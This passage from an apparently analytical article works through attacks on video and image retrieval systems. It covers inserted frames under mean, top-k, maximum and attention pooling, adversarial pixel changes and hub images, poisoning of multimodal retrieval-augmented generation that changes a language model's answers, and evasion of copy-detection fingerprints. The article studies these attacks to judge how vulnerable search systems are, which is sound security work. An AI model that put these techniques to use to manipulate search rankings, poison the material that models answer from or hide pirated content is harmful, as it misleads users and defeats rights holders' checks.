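Small timing differences can also make the sampler miss the inserted picture. Many videos run at 29.97 frames per second, so 30 frames last 1.001 seconds. Suppose a platform converts the omelette video from 25 to 29.97 frames per second, showing at each moment the frame that the original showed, and the software then samples every 30th frame. Each sample falls a millisecond later within its second than the one before. A car shown for the first 40 milliseconds of every second appears in the first 40 samples but not in the last 20. The attacker could cover the whole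 minute by showing each car for two frames, but this doubles the insertion rate to 8 per cent and keeps each picture on screen for 80 milliseconds. People need about 50 milliseconds to take in an image, according to vision research cited by Hosseini and colleagues.

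## How far can one inserted picture change a video's match to a query?

Once the software has sampled an inserted picture, the pooling formula determines how much the picture affects the video's match score. Some formulas dilute its effect among the other frames, while others allow that one picture to determine the entire score.

### Four pooling formulas

In these formulas, f₁ to fₙ are the embeddings of the n sampled frames and q is the embedding of the query, all scaled to length 1. Mean pooling averages the frames and compares the average with the query:

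score = cos(q, (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n)

Luo and colleagues call the result an "average frame".

Top-k pooling averages only the k frames that are most similar to the query:

score = cos(q, (1/k) Σ fᵢ), summed over the k frames with the highest cos(q, fᵢ)

The third formula takes the single best frame and ignores the rest:

score = max cos(q, fᵢ), over all n frames

The fourth, text-conditioned attention, comes from Gorti, Vouitsis and colleagues (2022), in *X-Pool*. It keeps all the frames but weights them by their relevance to the query. Learned matrices turn the query's embedding into a vector Q, and each frame's embedding into a vector Kᵢ for matching and a vector Vᵢ for content. Then:

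wᵢ = exp(Q · Kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(Q · Kⱼ / √d)

video vector = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Here d is the number of entries in Q, which is 512 in X-Pool, and the weights add up to 1. After another small layer, the software compares the video vector with the query by cosine similarity. The method behaves much like mean pooling when the weights are equal, and much like taking the maximum when one frame has nearly all the weight.

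The last three methods can pool only once the query is known, so the system has to store every frame's embedding instead of one vector per video. With 32 frames per video, the index for a million videos grows from about 3 gigabytes to about 100. Operators accept the larger index because a query often describes only part of a video. On MSR-VTT, Gorti and colleagues raised R@1 from 31.5 to 33.6 per cent by replacing mean pooling with top-3 pooling in an unmodified CLIP model, and from 42.1 to 44.6 per cent in one they had trained further on that dataset. Partly because the best k varied widely between captions, they developed the attention method, which reached 46.9 per cent.

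### One picture in twelve frames

Suppose the system samples 12 frames of the omelette video and one of them is a photograph of a sports car. The photograph's similarity to the query "sports car" is 0.30, and each cooking frame's is 0.15. For simplicity, the 11 cooking frames have the same embedding, and its similarity to the photograph's is 0.5. Before the attack, the video scores 0.15 under each of the first three formulas.

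Under mean pooling, the average similarity is (11 × 0.15 + 0.30) / 12 = 0.1625. The average vector has length √(11² + 1² + 2 × 11 × 0.5) / 12, or 0.961, which is slightly less than 1 because the photograph points in a different direction from the cooking frames. Cosine similarity divides by this length, so the score is 0.169.

Under top-3 pooling, the software averages the scores of the photograph and two cooking frames, which gives 0.227. Under max pooling, the result is the photograph's score of 0.30. The table repeats the calculation for more pictures.

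| Car pictures among 12 frames | Mean pooling | Top-3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The frame weights in a trained X-Pool model cannot be worked out by hand, but those at the start of training can. Gorti and colleagues began with matrices that leave the vectors unchanged, so each frame's weight was roughly proportional to e^(22.6 × similarity), where 22.6 is √512. The photograph would initially get about 30 times the weight of a cooking frame, or 73 per cent of the total, and the video would score about 0.29. Training changes the weights, but the method starts out much closer to the maximum than to the mean.

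Choosing a better photograph would not help much under mean pooling. If all frame embeddings have the same length, adding one frame to 11 identical ones can rotate their average by at most 5.2 degrees, the angle whose sine is 1/11. The cooking frames are 81.4 degrees from the query, so the smallest possible angle is 76.2 degrees, which gives a maximum score of 0.24. The picture has less effect in larger samples. The same photograph raises the score to 0.18 in a sample of 8 frames but only to 0.157 in a sample of 32. If the video's score is instead the maximum over its sampled frames, it is 0.30 for both sample sizes.

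The calculation applies to systems that encode each frame separately, as CLIP4Clip does in its simplest form. In many newer models, the output for each frame also depends on the other frames, so an inserted picture's influence could be larger or smaller than its share of the sample. No one seems to have published a measurement of that influence for a single ordinary picture.

### How high do real videos score?

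Whether 0.17 or 0.30 is a good score depends on the scores of genuine matches. Jing, Yang and Chu (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Excitation and Aggregation Design Adaptions in CLIP4Clip*, took 24 videos from MSR-VTT, sampled one frame per second and compared each frame with the video's own caption. They reported each video's lowest and highest frame similarity and its similarity after mean pooling. The table shows three of the videos and the averages for all 24.

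| Video | Frames | Lowest frame | Highest frame | Mean-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| video28 | 12 | 0.151 | 0.241 | 0.205 |
| video210 | 20 | 0.251 | 0.392 | 0.327 |
| video213 | 28 | 0.250 | 0.286 | 0.275 |
| Average of all 24 | 12 to 32 | 0.242 | 0.305 | 0.277 |

The mean-pooled score was lower than the highest-scoring frame's score in every video, by 0.029 on average. Jing and colleagues attribute the gap to frames unrelated to the caption. These videos contained no inserted pictures, so the gap occurs even in ordinary footage.

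A similarity of 0.30 also seems realistic for a well-chosen photograph, since the best frame of a genuine match averages 0.305. Suppose an attacker targets each of the 24 captions in turn, using pictures that score as in the worked example. Under mean pooling, one picture gives her a score of 0.17, lower than every genuine video's. Six pictures give her 0.26, which beats six of the 24 genuine videos. Under the maximum, one picture gives her 0.30, which beats 13 of them. This comparison combines measured scores with invented ones, and similarity scales differ between models, so it only illustrates the size of the effect.

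### Why the rank also depends on other videos

To rank first, the attacker's video has to get inside what Tian and colleagues call the "retrieval boundary", an imaginary sphere around the query that extends to the closest video. The closer the best genuine match is to the query, the smaller the sphere and the harder the attack.

Even under mean pooling, one inserted picture can be enough to put a video first if the competing videos match the query poorly. Suppose the picture raises an omelette video's score from 0.15 to 0.17. If the query is "sports car" and the platform has hundreds of real car videos that score above 0.25, the omelette video stays far down the list. But if the attacker chooses a subject that no video in the collection shows, and the best competitor scores 0.16, the same rise puts her video first. Rare subjects, new product names and events that nobody has filmed yet are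 probably the easiest targets.

Changing the pooling method also changes the competitors' scores. In Jing and colleagues' figures, switching from the mean to the maximum would raise the genuine videos' scores by 0.029 on average. In the worked example, the same switch raises the attacked video's score by 0.13, from 0.17 to 0.30. The attacked video gains more because its one relevant frame differs so much from the rest.

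### The splicing test of 2022

Gorti and colleagues tested how well X-Pool handles footage from other videos. They used the MSR-VTT test set of 1,000 videos, each with one caption that served as the query. They made altered versions of the set by inserting other randomly chosen test videos at random points in each video. X-Pool still sampled 12 evenly spaced frames, so each added video left fewer frames from the original. For example, with three added videos of the same length as the original, about three of the 12 frames would come from the original.

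The researchers searched the altered sets with the original captions. As they spliced in more videos, the median rank of the correct video fell from 2 to 46 under mean pooling, but only from 2 to 9 under X-Pool. Mean pooling averaged in the added scenes, while X-Pool could give most of the weight to the frames that matched the caption.

The researchers tested a search system by adding whole videos, to imitate videos with many scene changes rather than deliberate deception. Whole videos take up a much larger share of the sample than a few still images would, so the test does not measure an attack with single pictures. The researchers reported only the rank of the wanted video, which shows how well each method resists suppression of that video. The models tested are now four years old.

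Some promotion may nevertheless have occurred by accident. The inserted footage came from the same test set, so footage matching a caption could also appear inside other videos. A method that concentrates on the best frames should score those videos almost as highly as the original. If three others contained the footage, the original might rank anywhere from first to fourth. This could explain part of X-Pool's fall from 2 to 9, but the effect cannot be separated from dilution using the median rank of the wanted video.

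Because X-Pool would be slow on a large collection, Gorti and colleagues suggest using it only to rerank the 100 best candidates under mean pooling. On MSR-VTT, this did not change R@1, R@5 or R@10. However, 100 candidates were a tenth of that collection, and would be only one in 10,000 videos in a collection of a million.

The shortlist makes promotion harder because the attacker's video must first pass the mean-pooled stage, where one picture adds little. But it removes some of the protection against suppression. A spliced video at rank 46 out of 1,000 is still shortlisted. At the same relative position among a million videos, it would rank near 45,000, and X-Pool would not process it.

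### The trade-off between suppression and promotion

Reversing the roles in the worked example shows how inserted images can suppress a video. Suppose someone uploads a pirated football match with landscapes inserted so that they fill 11 of the 12 sampled frames. For the query "football match", the remaining football frame scores 0.30 and each landscape scores 0.15. Mean pooling lowers the video's score from 0.30 to 0.16, which may drop it from the results, while taking the maximum keeps it at 0.30.

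The maximum gives both the football match and the omelette video a high score because one of the 12 frames in each matches the query. That frame is original footage in the football match and an inserted picture of a car in the omelette video, but the formula can't distinguish frames the uploader added from original ones. Mean pooling limits how much one inserted picture can raise a video's score, but it also allows unrelated footage to push a real match far down the results.

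Taking the maximum also makes it easier to target several queries at once, because the attacker no longer needs a single vector that is close to all of them. She could insert a picture of a car for one query, a beach for another and a football stadium for a third. Each picture would get its full score for its own query, whereas under mean pooling each would weaken the others' effect.

An operator cannot remove inserted pictures simply by discarding very brief matches, because some correct results are also very brief. *TF-PRVR* (Kim and Eom, 2026) gives figures for three datasets in which only part of each video matches the query. In two of them, ActivityNet Captions and TVR, the shortest relevant moment takes up 0.48 per cent of its video. In the one-minute omelette video, that would be about seven frames, or 0.3 seconds.

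Experiments support only the resistance to suppression. The claim that query-focused pooling makes promotion easier comes from a calculation using the formulas. There seems to be no published test of how far one ordinary picture promotes a video in text-to-video retrieval, either with X-Pool or with the models of 2026. Tian and colleagues measured promotion, but they altered every frame.

### Current systems that use the best frame

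The calculation applies most directly to RELAY, a system that Xu, Wu and colleagues built to find both the right video and the right moment in it (*Towards Agentic Video Corpus Moment Retrieval*, 2026). In its first stage, RELAY samples two frames per second, embeds each one with a small Alibaba model and scores the video by its best-matching frame. A one-minute video yields 120 frames, and an inserted picture can raise the video's score by appearing in only one of them.

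RELAY then applies a correction for videos that match many queries and crowd out the correct results. It averages a video's 20 highest scores across all the queries it has received and subtracts 0.75 times that average. This correction would probably do little against a single inserted picture. If the omelette video already scores 0.30 for 20 cooking queries, its penalty is 0.225 before the attack, and adding a car picture that also scores 0.30 doesn't raise it. A real car video that scores 0.30 for 20 car queries would have the same penalty.

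The next stage could be a greater obstacle. A model writes notes on the scenes, people, objects and actions in each of the ten best candidates, using at most 64 evenly spaced frames per video, and a language model ranks the candidates from these notes. RELAY combines the two rankings by giving each video this score:

1 / (60 + rank by notes) + 1 / (60 + rank by frames)

Suppose the omelette video ranks first by frames and tenth by notes, while a real car video ranks second by frames and first by notes. The car video then ranks higher overall, with a score of 0.0325 against 0.0307. However, the notes may not always reveal that the picture is unrelated to the footage. They could list the car if the inserted picture is among the 64 frames. If they omit the car, the language model does not treat the omission as proof that the video contains no car. Xu and colleagues did not test the system against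 inserted pictures.

### Matching each word separately

Some systems go further and compare every word of the query with every frame, a method called late interaction. Martin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Video-ColBERT*, represent a query by M vectors q₁ to q_M, roughly one per word. Each vector takes its best match among the frames, and the score is the average of these matches:

score = (1/M) Σⱼ maxᵢ (qⱼ · fᵢ)

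Their model calculates this score twice, once for separately encoded frames and once for frames that a transformer has processed together, and adds the two results. On MSR-VTT, it reached an R@1 of 48.1 per cent, compared with 42.1 per cent for mean pooling of separate frames with the same image encoder. Martin and colleagues used the words to select frames, but not the reverse, so that frames unrelated to the query would not lower a video's score.

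When frames are encoded separately, adding a frame to the sample can never lower such a score for any query. Inserted pictures can then suppress a video only by replacing relevant frames in the sample. This does not hold when a transformer has processed the frames together.

Late interaction may also give a video a higher score for a combination that no single frame shows. Suppose the query is "sports car in a kitchen" and we count only the words "car" and "kitchen". The inserted photograph scores 0.30 for "car" and 0.10 for "kitchen", and the cooking frames score the reverse. Each frame averages 0.20, but late interaction takes "car" from the photograph and "kitchen" from a cooking frame, so the video scores 0.30.

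*CLaMR* (2025) applies the same principle to an index of frames, speech, on-screen text and metadata. It matches each query word to the best match from any of these sources, so an attacker could use an inserted picture to match one word and the video's description to match another.

### Indexes that combine clips and frames

Another group of systems uses both the mean and the maximum. According to Kim and Eom, existing methods for partly relevant videos divide each video into a fixed number of clips, often 32, and average the frames within each clip. They then take the best clip and the best frame and combine the two scores:

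score = α × best clip + (1 − α) × best frame

For one such method, GMMFormer, the best value of α was 0.6 on ActivityNet Captions and 0.8 on Charades-STA, a dataset of short indoor videos.

An inserted picture has little effect on the clip score. Clips in ActivityNet Captions average 204 frames, so with the similarities from the worked example, one picture would raise the clip score from 0.150 to only 0.151. But the frame score would rise to 0.30. The combined score would be 0.21 with α at 0.6 and 0.18 with α at 0.8, compared with 0.30 under the maximum alone. These figures assume that the software embeds each frame separately and without further training. GMMFormer does not do this, so its real scores would differ.

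Kim and Eom found that the best clip and the best frame often came from different parts of the video. Their method divides a video into segments of several lengths and favours moments that match the query at more than one length, to suppress isolated false matches. A single picture of a car in a cooking scene would be such a match, since the longer segments around it show cooking. The method might therefore resist promotion better than the plain maximum while still finding short genuine scenes. However, Kim and Eom designed it for ordinary retrieval errors and report no test with inserted pictures.

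## What do computed frames and pixel changes add to ordinary pictures?

A photograph of a car changes a video's labels or embedding because the model recognises the car, as a person would. A computed picture can change them without showing anything relevant. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel value affects a model's output, then changes many pixels slightly to bring the output closer to her goal. She repeats this many times, cutting back any change that exceeds a fixed limit, often 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The finished frame can still look like an omelette to a viewer even though its embedding is close to that of another subject. But the changes are calculated for one model and may have little effect on another.

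In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) attacked video classifiers by adding a few closing frames with a text such as "thanks for watching" and altering pixels only in those frames. The original footage was unchanged. The attack was universal, meaning the same changes had to work for many different videos. It had a high success rate on two datasets and six classifiers, and it transferred well from one network to another. The researchers attributed this mostly to the closing frames themselves. The shared ending moved every video closer to the border between classes, so the pixel changes only had to push it across.

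That study measured misclassification, not search, and a search system may miss the closing frames. If a two-second card is added to the end of the one-minute omelette video, a system that takes one frame per second and keeps the first 32 never processes the card. If the system instead takes 32 evenly spaced frames, usually one of them shows the card. Under mean pooling, the geometric limit from the previous section also applies to computed frames. When the other 31 frames are identical, a single frame can turn the average by less than two degrees. In the worked example, that raises the score for "sports car" from 0.15 to at most 0.18, compared with 0.157 for an ordinary photograph. To raise the score further, the attacker has to change more frames. She can't put a car in every frame without losing the cooking video, but she can make faint changes to them all.

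### Promoting a video by altering every frame

Tian and colleagues took this approach in ViPro, which they present as the first attack designed to promote videos in text-to-video retrieval. They tested it on three models published in 2022 and 2023. Singularity samples 4 frames per video, while DRL and Cap4Video sample 12. Because ViPro alters every frame, the attacker doesn't need to predict which ones the model will sample, and mean pooling can't dilute the changes by averaging them with unaltered frames.

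To rank first for several queries, a video has to lie where their retrieval boundaries overlap. The attacker cannot calculate that region, because its size depends on the rival videos, which she doesn't have. ViPro therefore tries to raise the video's similarity to all the target queries. Simply maximising the sum of the similarities has a drawback: a small gain on a query that the video already matches well counts as much as the same gain on one that it matches badly. Tian and colleagues replaced the sum with an exponential loss, a quantity that the calculation tries to make small. Applied to each query separately, it is:

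loss = Σ exp(−s_q), summed over the target queries q

Here s_q is the video's similarity to query q. The lower the similarity, the more a small improvement reduces the loss, so the changes favour the queries that the video still matches least well. With plain cosine similarities this preference is mild, since the same small improvement reduces the loss only 16 per cent more for a query at 0.15 than for one at 0.30.

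For attacks on unknown models, ViPro also groups the frames into clips, because pixel changes that suit a shot of a frying pan may conflict with those that suit a shot of a garden, and averaging the two could weaken both. The software starts a new clip when the embeddings of neighbouring frames differ by an angle of 30 degrees or more, as long as the current clip already contains about a quarter of the sampled frames. It computes the changes for each clip separately and gives less weight to queries that match the clip poorly. This weighting works against the exponential loss, which favours distant queries, and sacrifices a match with an outlying query if that helps the video get inside the boundaries of the others. Clips and weights together had a modest effect, raising the average R@1 on the other two models from 14.06 to 16.90 per cent for attacks computed on DRL.

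For each video, Tian and colleagues selected 20 captions for which Singularity already ranked the video among the top 20 of 1,000. They used ten to compute the changes and the other ten as test queries. Before the attack, the videos ranked first on Singularity for 4.87 per cent of the test queries and in the top five for 22.94 per cent, close to the 5 and 25 per cent that an even spread over the top 20 would give. ViPro was therefore moving videos from somewhere in the top 20 to first place. The experiment did not test whether it could make a video appear for an unrelated query, such as an omelette video for "sports car".

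The table shows R@1 on MSR-VTT, here the share of test queries for which the altered video ranked first.

| Attacker's knowledge | Singularity | DRL | Cap4Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.87% | 4.29% | 3.76% |
| White-box | 47.81% | 61.24% | 75.20% |
| White-box, no limit on pixel changes | 66.85% | 87.37% | 93.61% |
| Grey-box (encoders only) | 8.71% | 42.35% | 1.99% |

With full knowledge of the model, the attack worked well on all three, and on two other datasets with Singularity (46.66 per cent on ActivityNet and 40.54 per cent on DiDeMo). Much of this success does not depend on ViPro's design. Co-Attack, an older method for single images that the researchers adapted for comparison, reached 75.04 per cent on Cap4Video. On Singularity, however, Co-Attack reached only 9.51 per cent, and SGA, another adapted method, reached 19.30 per cent.

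Even with no limit on the pixel changes, the attack still failed on some test queries. Tian and colleagues attribute this to Singularity's smaller spherical boundaries, which result from the model giving the best genuine matches higher similarities than other models do. Computing the changes for more queries did not solve the problem either. On Singularity, the attack's performance fell steadily as the number of queries rose from 10 to 500, because the additional queries were less and less related to the video.

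The grey-box results varied far more. The attacker had to use cosine similarity in place of the component that compares video and text. That worked on DRL and gained about four points on Singularity (about three in a second table of the same test), but on Cap4Video the altered videos did worse than the originals. Cap4Video has an additional transformer that combines the frames before the comparison. When Tian and colleagues gave the attacker access to that transformer, R@1 rose from 1.99 to 77.10 per cent. The frames were as easy to alter as before, but the attacker's earlier calculations had left out the step that combines them. Many current embedding models also process frames together, so access to an image encoder alone may be of little use against them.

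### Why computed changes often fail on another model

In the black-box tests, the attacker computed the changes on one model and used them against another. The test queries were category names such as "sports" and "cooking". They came only from the ten of MSR-VTT's 20 categories where the models' search results were best.

| Model used to compute the changes | R@1 on Singularity | R@1 on DRL | R@1 on Cap4Video |
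|---|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | 5.21% | 1.42% | 0.79% |
| Singularity | – | 1.58% | 0.32% |
| DRL | 7.74% | – | 26.05% |
| Cap4Video | 7.63% | 26.05% | – |

The rise from 0.79 to 26.05 per cent is the strongest evidence that someone can promote a video without access to the target model. But DRL and Cap4Video use the same kind of image encoder, while Singularity uses a different one. Between models with different encoders, the largest gain was 2.5 percentage points, and one attack lowered the videos' ranks. An ordinary photograph of a car doesn't depend on the models having similar encoders.

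Recent work on single images is consistent with this. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested a new attack on models that match images with captions. On the Flickr30k dataset, its transfer rate measured over the first ten results was 17.58 per cent, almost double that of an earlier attack.

Transfer can also fail because the target model samples frames that the attacker did not change. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this on models that answer questions about videos, in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*. One of their comparison attacks altered only the sampled key frames and used Video-LLaMA to compute the changes. It succeeded on 64.14 per cent of questions with Video-LLaMA, but on an average of only 17 per cent with three other models. When the researchers copied each key frame's changes to the frames around it, that average rose to 22 per cent. Missed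 frames therefore explained only a small part of the failure, which was mostly due to the changes being fitted to Video-LLaMA.

Huang and colleagues did much better when they computed the changes on BLIP-2, a model for single images and text, and copied them across the video in the same way. Their average success rate over four video models was 57.98 per cent. They argue that changes computed on a video model are fitted too closely to how that model combines frames, whereas lower-level image features are more widely shared. This attack only has to make the answer wrong, which almost any change of direction in the embedding might do. Moving a video up the search ranks requires a change in one particular direction, so the same transfer rate would be surprising in a test of search ranks.

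A platform that keeps its model secret may still be vulnerable if the attacker has a similar one. Companies often build on a small number of public encoders, so an attacker who guesses the right family could be in the same position as one who uses DRL to attack Cap4Video. Tian and colleagues did not test a commercial platform. They expect the attack to matter most for new uploads, which have no viewing figures yet, so their ranking depends more on the images.

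### One picture for many queries

An ordinary photograph matches searches for what it shows, but a computed picture can match thousands of unrelated searches at once. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, built such pictures by exploiting hubness, the tendency of some items in a space with many dimensions to lie unusually close to many others. Hubs also occur by accident, but in a test collection of 5,000 images and 25,000 captions, the worst natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, while a deliberately altered image ranked first for 21,136.

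To make a hub, the researchers took 100 random captions as sample queries and calculated the centre of their embeddings:

c = (1/n) Σ qᵢ / ‖qᵢ‖, summed over the n sample queries

They then altered an image, by at most 16 steps per pixel value, to bring its embedding as close as possible to c. This works because text and image embeddings stay partly separate in the shared vector space. In ImageBind, one of the models tested, an image has an average similarity of only 0.311 to its own caption. The captions lie much closer together, with an average similarity of 0.454 to their common centre. An image moved towards that centre can therefore rank above the correct images without closely matching any one caption, and the hubs reached an average similarity of 0.392. When the queries were images, hubs made by the same method ranked first for only 4 to 20 per cent of them, because images already lie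 fairly close to one another.

Adding one hub to the collection reduced R@1 for the correct images on ImageBind from 48.4 to 10.9 per cent. R@10 fell only from 81.0 to 79.8 per cent, because a single hub can push the other results down by only one place.

A picture that appears for every query would soon attract attention, and Zhang and colleagues also made hubs for single concepts. Hubs for captions that shared a word, such as "car", ranked first for 28.6 per cent of those captions. Hubs for clusters of captions with similar meanings ranked first for all the captions in their cluster, and for 8.6 per cent of the whole query set. The researchers seem to have tested these hubs on the same captions they used to compute them. In a more informative experiment, they computed cluster hubs from MSR-VTT's video captions and tested them on similar captions from the image collection. The hubs still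 ranked first for 91.1 per cent of these, so an attacker who targets the centre of a group of similar phrasings doesn't need to guess the exact one.

Transfer again depended on related encoders. Zhang and colleagues computed hubs on three models at a time and tested them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 76 per cent of queries on ImageBind and on one version of OpenCLIP, but ImageBind is built on that version's encoder, so in both tests the three models included one closely related to the fourth. On the other two models, the figure was 0.2 per cent or less. Attackers without a related model can instead send altered images to a service and keep the changes that bring the embedding closer to the target. With up to 100,000 requests per hub, this method produced images that ranked first for 0.7 to 5.0 per cent of queries and in the top ten for 15 to 23 per cent.

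None of these experiments searched a video collection, and MSR-VTT supplied only captions, but a rough calculation suggests how a hub might behave as an inserted frame. Suppose that in the earlier example with 12 sampled frames, the 11 cooking frames score 0.15 for a query and one hub frame scores 0.39. Mean pooling gives the video about 0.18, hardly more than it would get with an ordinary car photograph, while an index that uses the best frame gives it 0.39. More importantly, the hub could raise the video's score for a large share of all queries, while the car photograph affects only searches about cars. The scores come from different models, so the comparison shows only that a hub would be far more dangerous under the maximum than under the mean.

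### Visibility and compression

ViPro changes every frame, but a moderator stepping through the video sees only cooking, perhaps with a faint texture. This is less noticeable than a single inserted picture of a car, so the number of altered frames is a poor guide to visibility here. ViPro's strength depends partly on the size of the changes. For the image hubs on ImageBind, halving the limit on pixel changes from 16 to 8 lowered R@1 from 85.1 to 62.8 per cent, while doubling it to 32 raised R@1 by only about five points.

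Compression is more likely to weaken computed changes than photographs, which may explain why adversarial examples failed against Google's service in 2017. Later attacks withstood compression better. On Singularity, ViPro's white-box R@1 fell from 47.81 to 34.85 per cent after ordinary JPEG compression, so most of the effect survived.

An attacker can also prepare for the loss. Zhang and colleagues included compression, blur, colour shifts and changes of perspective when they calculated a hub, and it still ranked first for 24.6 per cent of queries. The preparation makes the hub less effective, since the same kind of hub ranked first for 85.1 per cent when nothing interfered with the image.

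Both tests treated each frame as a separate image, but platforms compress neighbouring frames together and may change the resolution or frame rate. This processing would probably weaken pixel changes that vary from frame to frame more than those that stay the same throughout a clip, though neither study measured this.

### Collections from which a language model answers

Search results increasingly go to a language model instead of a person. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection for material related to a question, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. An attacker who adds a misleading item to the collection, which researchers call poisoning it, can change the answer without the user seeing the item. The attack works only if the search finds the item and the model produces the answer the attacker wants from it.

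Computed images can pass both. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) covers collections of document pages stored as images. When the attacker had full knowledge of the models, the poisoned page always ranked first in searches that used a CLIP model, but in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases with ColPali, which compares queries and pages in finer detail. In one variant, a single image had to come up for a whole cluster of queries and produce the same answer to each, much like a concept hub. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a similar division in earlier work between poisoning for chosen queries and global poisoning. Other attacks add text. In *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), the attacker inserts pairs of images and texts, so the false answer can come from the text.

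*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used an image-editing model to alter one visible detail in a genuine picture related to the question, without using text or computed pixel changes. If the question is how many toes a rooster has, for example, the altered detail is the foot. A model that captions or embeds the whole picture still registers a rooster, so the search finds it. The question then directs the answering model's attention to the altered foot. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about either model, because the edit works through its visible content, just as an inserted photograph does.

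The team added 1,260 edited pictures to collections of up to 30,000 ordinary ones, and only the top result went to the answering model. In the largest collections, the edited picture ranked first and produced the intended wrong answer in 40.16 to 65.40 per cent of cases, depending on the models. Even when a model could answer correctly without any picture, the edited picture changed its answer more than 60 per cent of the time on average.

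Two features of the test probably raised these rates. Liang and colleagues counted only edits that had passed an automatic check, about 73 per cent of those they attempted. The competing pictures came from general photo collections, and most were not about the subject of the question, so they provided little competition. A collection with a hundred unaltered pictures of roosters would be harder to poison.

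Better search models did not offer protection. In the 30,000-picture version of one collection, an older CLIP model ranked the edited picture first for 66.75 per cent of questions, and a small embedding model from Alibaba's current series did so for 84.05 per cent. Because the edited picture is relevant to the question, a model that is better at finding relevant pictures finds it more often. The same may be true of ordinary inserted photographs, since a model that more reliably recognises a car in a single frame would be more reliably misled by that frame.

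No published study appears to have tested a poisoned collection of videos. The closest is *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* (2025), which concerns frame selection within a single video. Some systems select frames by their relevance to the user's question instead of at fixed times. The researchers attacked three such selection methods with six video models, using videos built from harmful clips. For clips of violence and crime, their attack succeeded in 73 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 69 per cent for simpler methods. An attacker can therefore manipulate a sampling rule that depends on content, even if she cannot predict when it will take frames.

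In a video collection, a misleading frame would have to be sampled twice, because the search model and the answering model may use different frames. RELAY, for example, searches a one-minute video with 120 frames but writes its notes from at most 64. If it took those 64 from the same 120, a single altered frame that influenced the search would have about an even chance of reaching the notes. A detail edited as Liang and colleagues describe could stay on screen for two seconds without looking out of place, and evenly spaced sampling would include it both times.

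## Can inserted or altered frames defeat search by example video?

A rights holder can use search by example to look for pirated copies of a film on a platform, or the platform may compare each new upload with a register of protected films. The attacker controls a video in the index in the first case, as she does in text search, and the query in the second. Either way, she usually wants to keep her copy from matching the original.

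Embeddings made for text search place videos of two different football matches close together, so they are little help in finding copies. Copy detection therefore relies on fingerprints, which are compact codes that hardly change when someone compresses, shrinks or brightens a video but differ between separate recordings of similar scenes.

### One code per video, or one per frame

PDQ, Meta's open fingerprint for single images, is typical of the older kind. It reduces the image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, measures how strongly broad patterns of light and dark occur in it, and stores the result as 256 bits. To compare two images, it counts the bits that differ. A video version, vPDQ, computes one fingerprint per second of video and treats two frames as a match if at most 31 bits differ. It scores a candidate video by the share of the query's frames that have a match. Newer fingerprints come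 from neural networks such as SSCD, which was trained to recognise edited copies, and DINOv2, a general image model that also does this fairly well.

A system can condense the frame codes into one code for the whole video, for instance by averaging them, or it can keep the frame codes and align the matches in time. Alignment often works by voting. If second 10 of the query matches second 310 of a film, and second 11 matches second 311, each pair counts as a vote for an offset of 300 seconds. The system picks the film with the most votes for a single offset.

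In principle, foreign footage should disrupt search that averages frame embeddings more than search that aligns individual frames. Suppose a ten-minute upload contains 30 seconds of a protected film. For simplicity, assume that all frames from the same source have the same embedding and that embeddings from different sources have a similarity of 0.2. The upload's average embedding then scores 0.25 against the right film and 0.21 against an unrelated one, which is a small margin when searching a large index. Frame matching still finds about 30 frames that agree on one time offset, regardless of the surrounding footage.

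### The benchmark of October 2026

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) measured this most directly in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, and their results partly contradict this reasoning. They compared openly available fingerprinting methods for images, sound and video, including eight for video. Their video index held 443 five-second clips from four animated or effects-heavy open films and a set of standard test sequences. They edited 120 of these clips in 24 ways and searched the index with the edited versions.

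The edit labelled "Inserted" put 2.5 seconds of a registered clip into five seconds of another clip. The wanted footage was one continuous piece, unlike the single pictures in the 2017 experiments. The table shows Recall@1 for this edit, two others, and all 3,000 queries, including the unedited clips.

| Fingerprint | What the system compares | All queries | Inserted | Crop to half of each side | Picture-in-picture |
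|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD, averaged | One code per clip | 0.958 | 0.950 | 0.983 | 0.108 |
| DINOv2-S, averaged | One code per clip | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.917 | 0.200 |
| SSCD frames | Frames, aligned in time | 0.921 | 0.658 | 0.917 | 0.067 |
| DINOv2-S frames | Frames, aligned in time | 0.872 | 0.525 | 0.592 | 0.125 |
| ISCC Video-256 | One code per clip | 0.801 | 0.575 | 0.108 | 0.008 |
| TMK+PDQF | One code with timing information | 0.778 | 0.583 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
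| ISCC Video-64 | One code per clip | 0.731 | 0.333 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| vPDQ | Frames, without alignment | 0.628 | 0.342 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

After the insertion, the ISCC codes, an international standard, lost a large part of their matches, as expected for a short code that covers a whole clip. But frame matching also became much less accurate, while the averaged learned descriptors were barely affected.

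Each figure for the insertion is based on 120 queries, so 0.658 means 79 of 120 clips. A binomial calculation gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.57 to 0.74 for SSCD frames and 0.91 to 0.98 for averaged DINOv2-S. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the clips come from the same few films, but the gap between averaging and frame matching is still too wide to be due to chance. The intervals for all queries together are much narrower, for example 0.90 to 0.93 for SSCD frames.

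The simple model above can explain why averaging still found the right clip. If the host clip kept its full length, a third of the query came from the registered clip. The query's average would then score 0.58 against that clip and 0.25 against an unrelated one. That is far below the 1.0 of a perfect copy, but the right clip still ranks first. If the host clip had also been in the index, it would have scored 0.91 and ranked first instead, so the high figures suggest that it usually wasn't there. In a real register, if an uploader hid one protected film inside a longer one, averaging might identify only the longer film.

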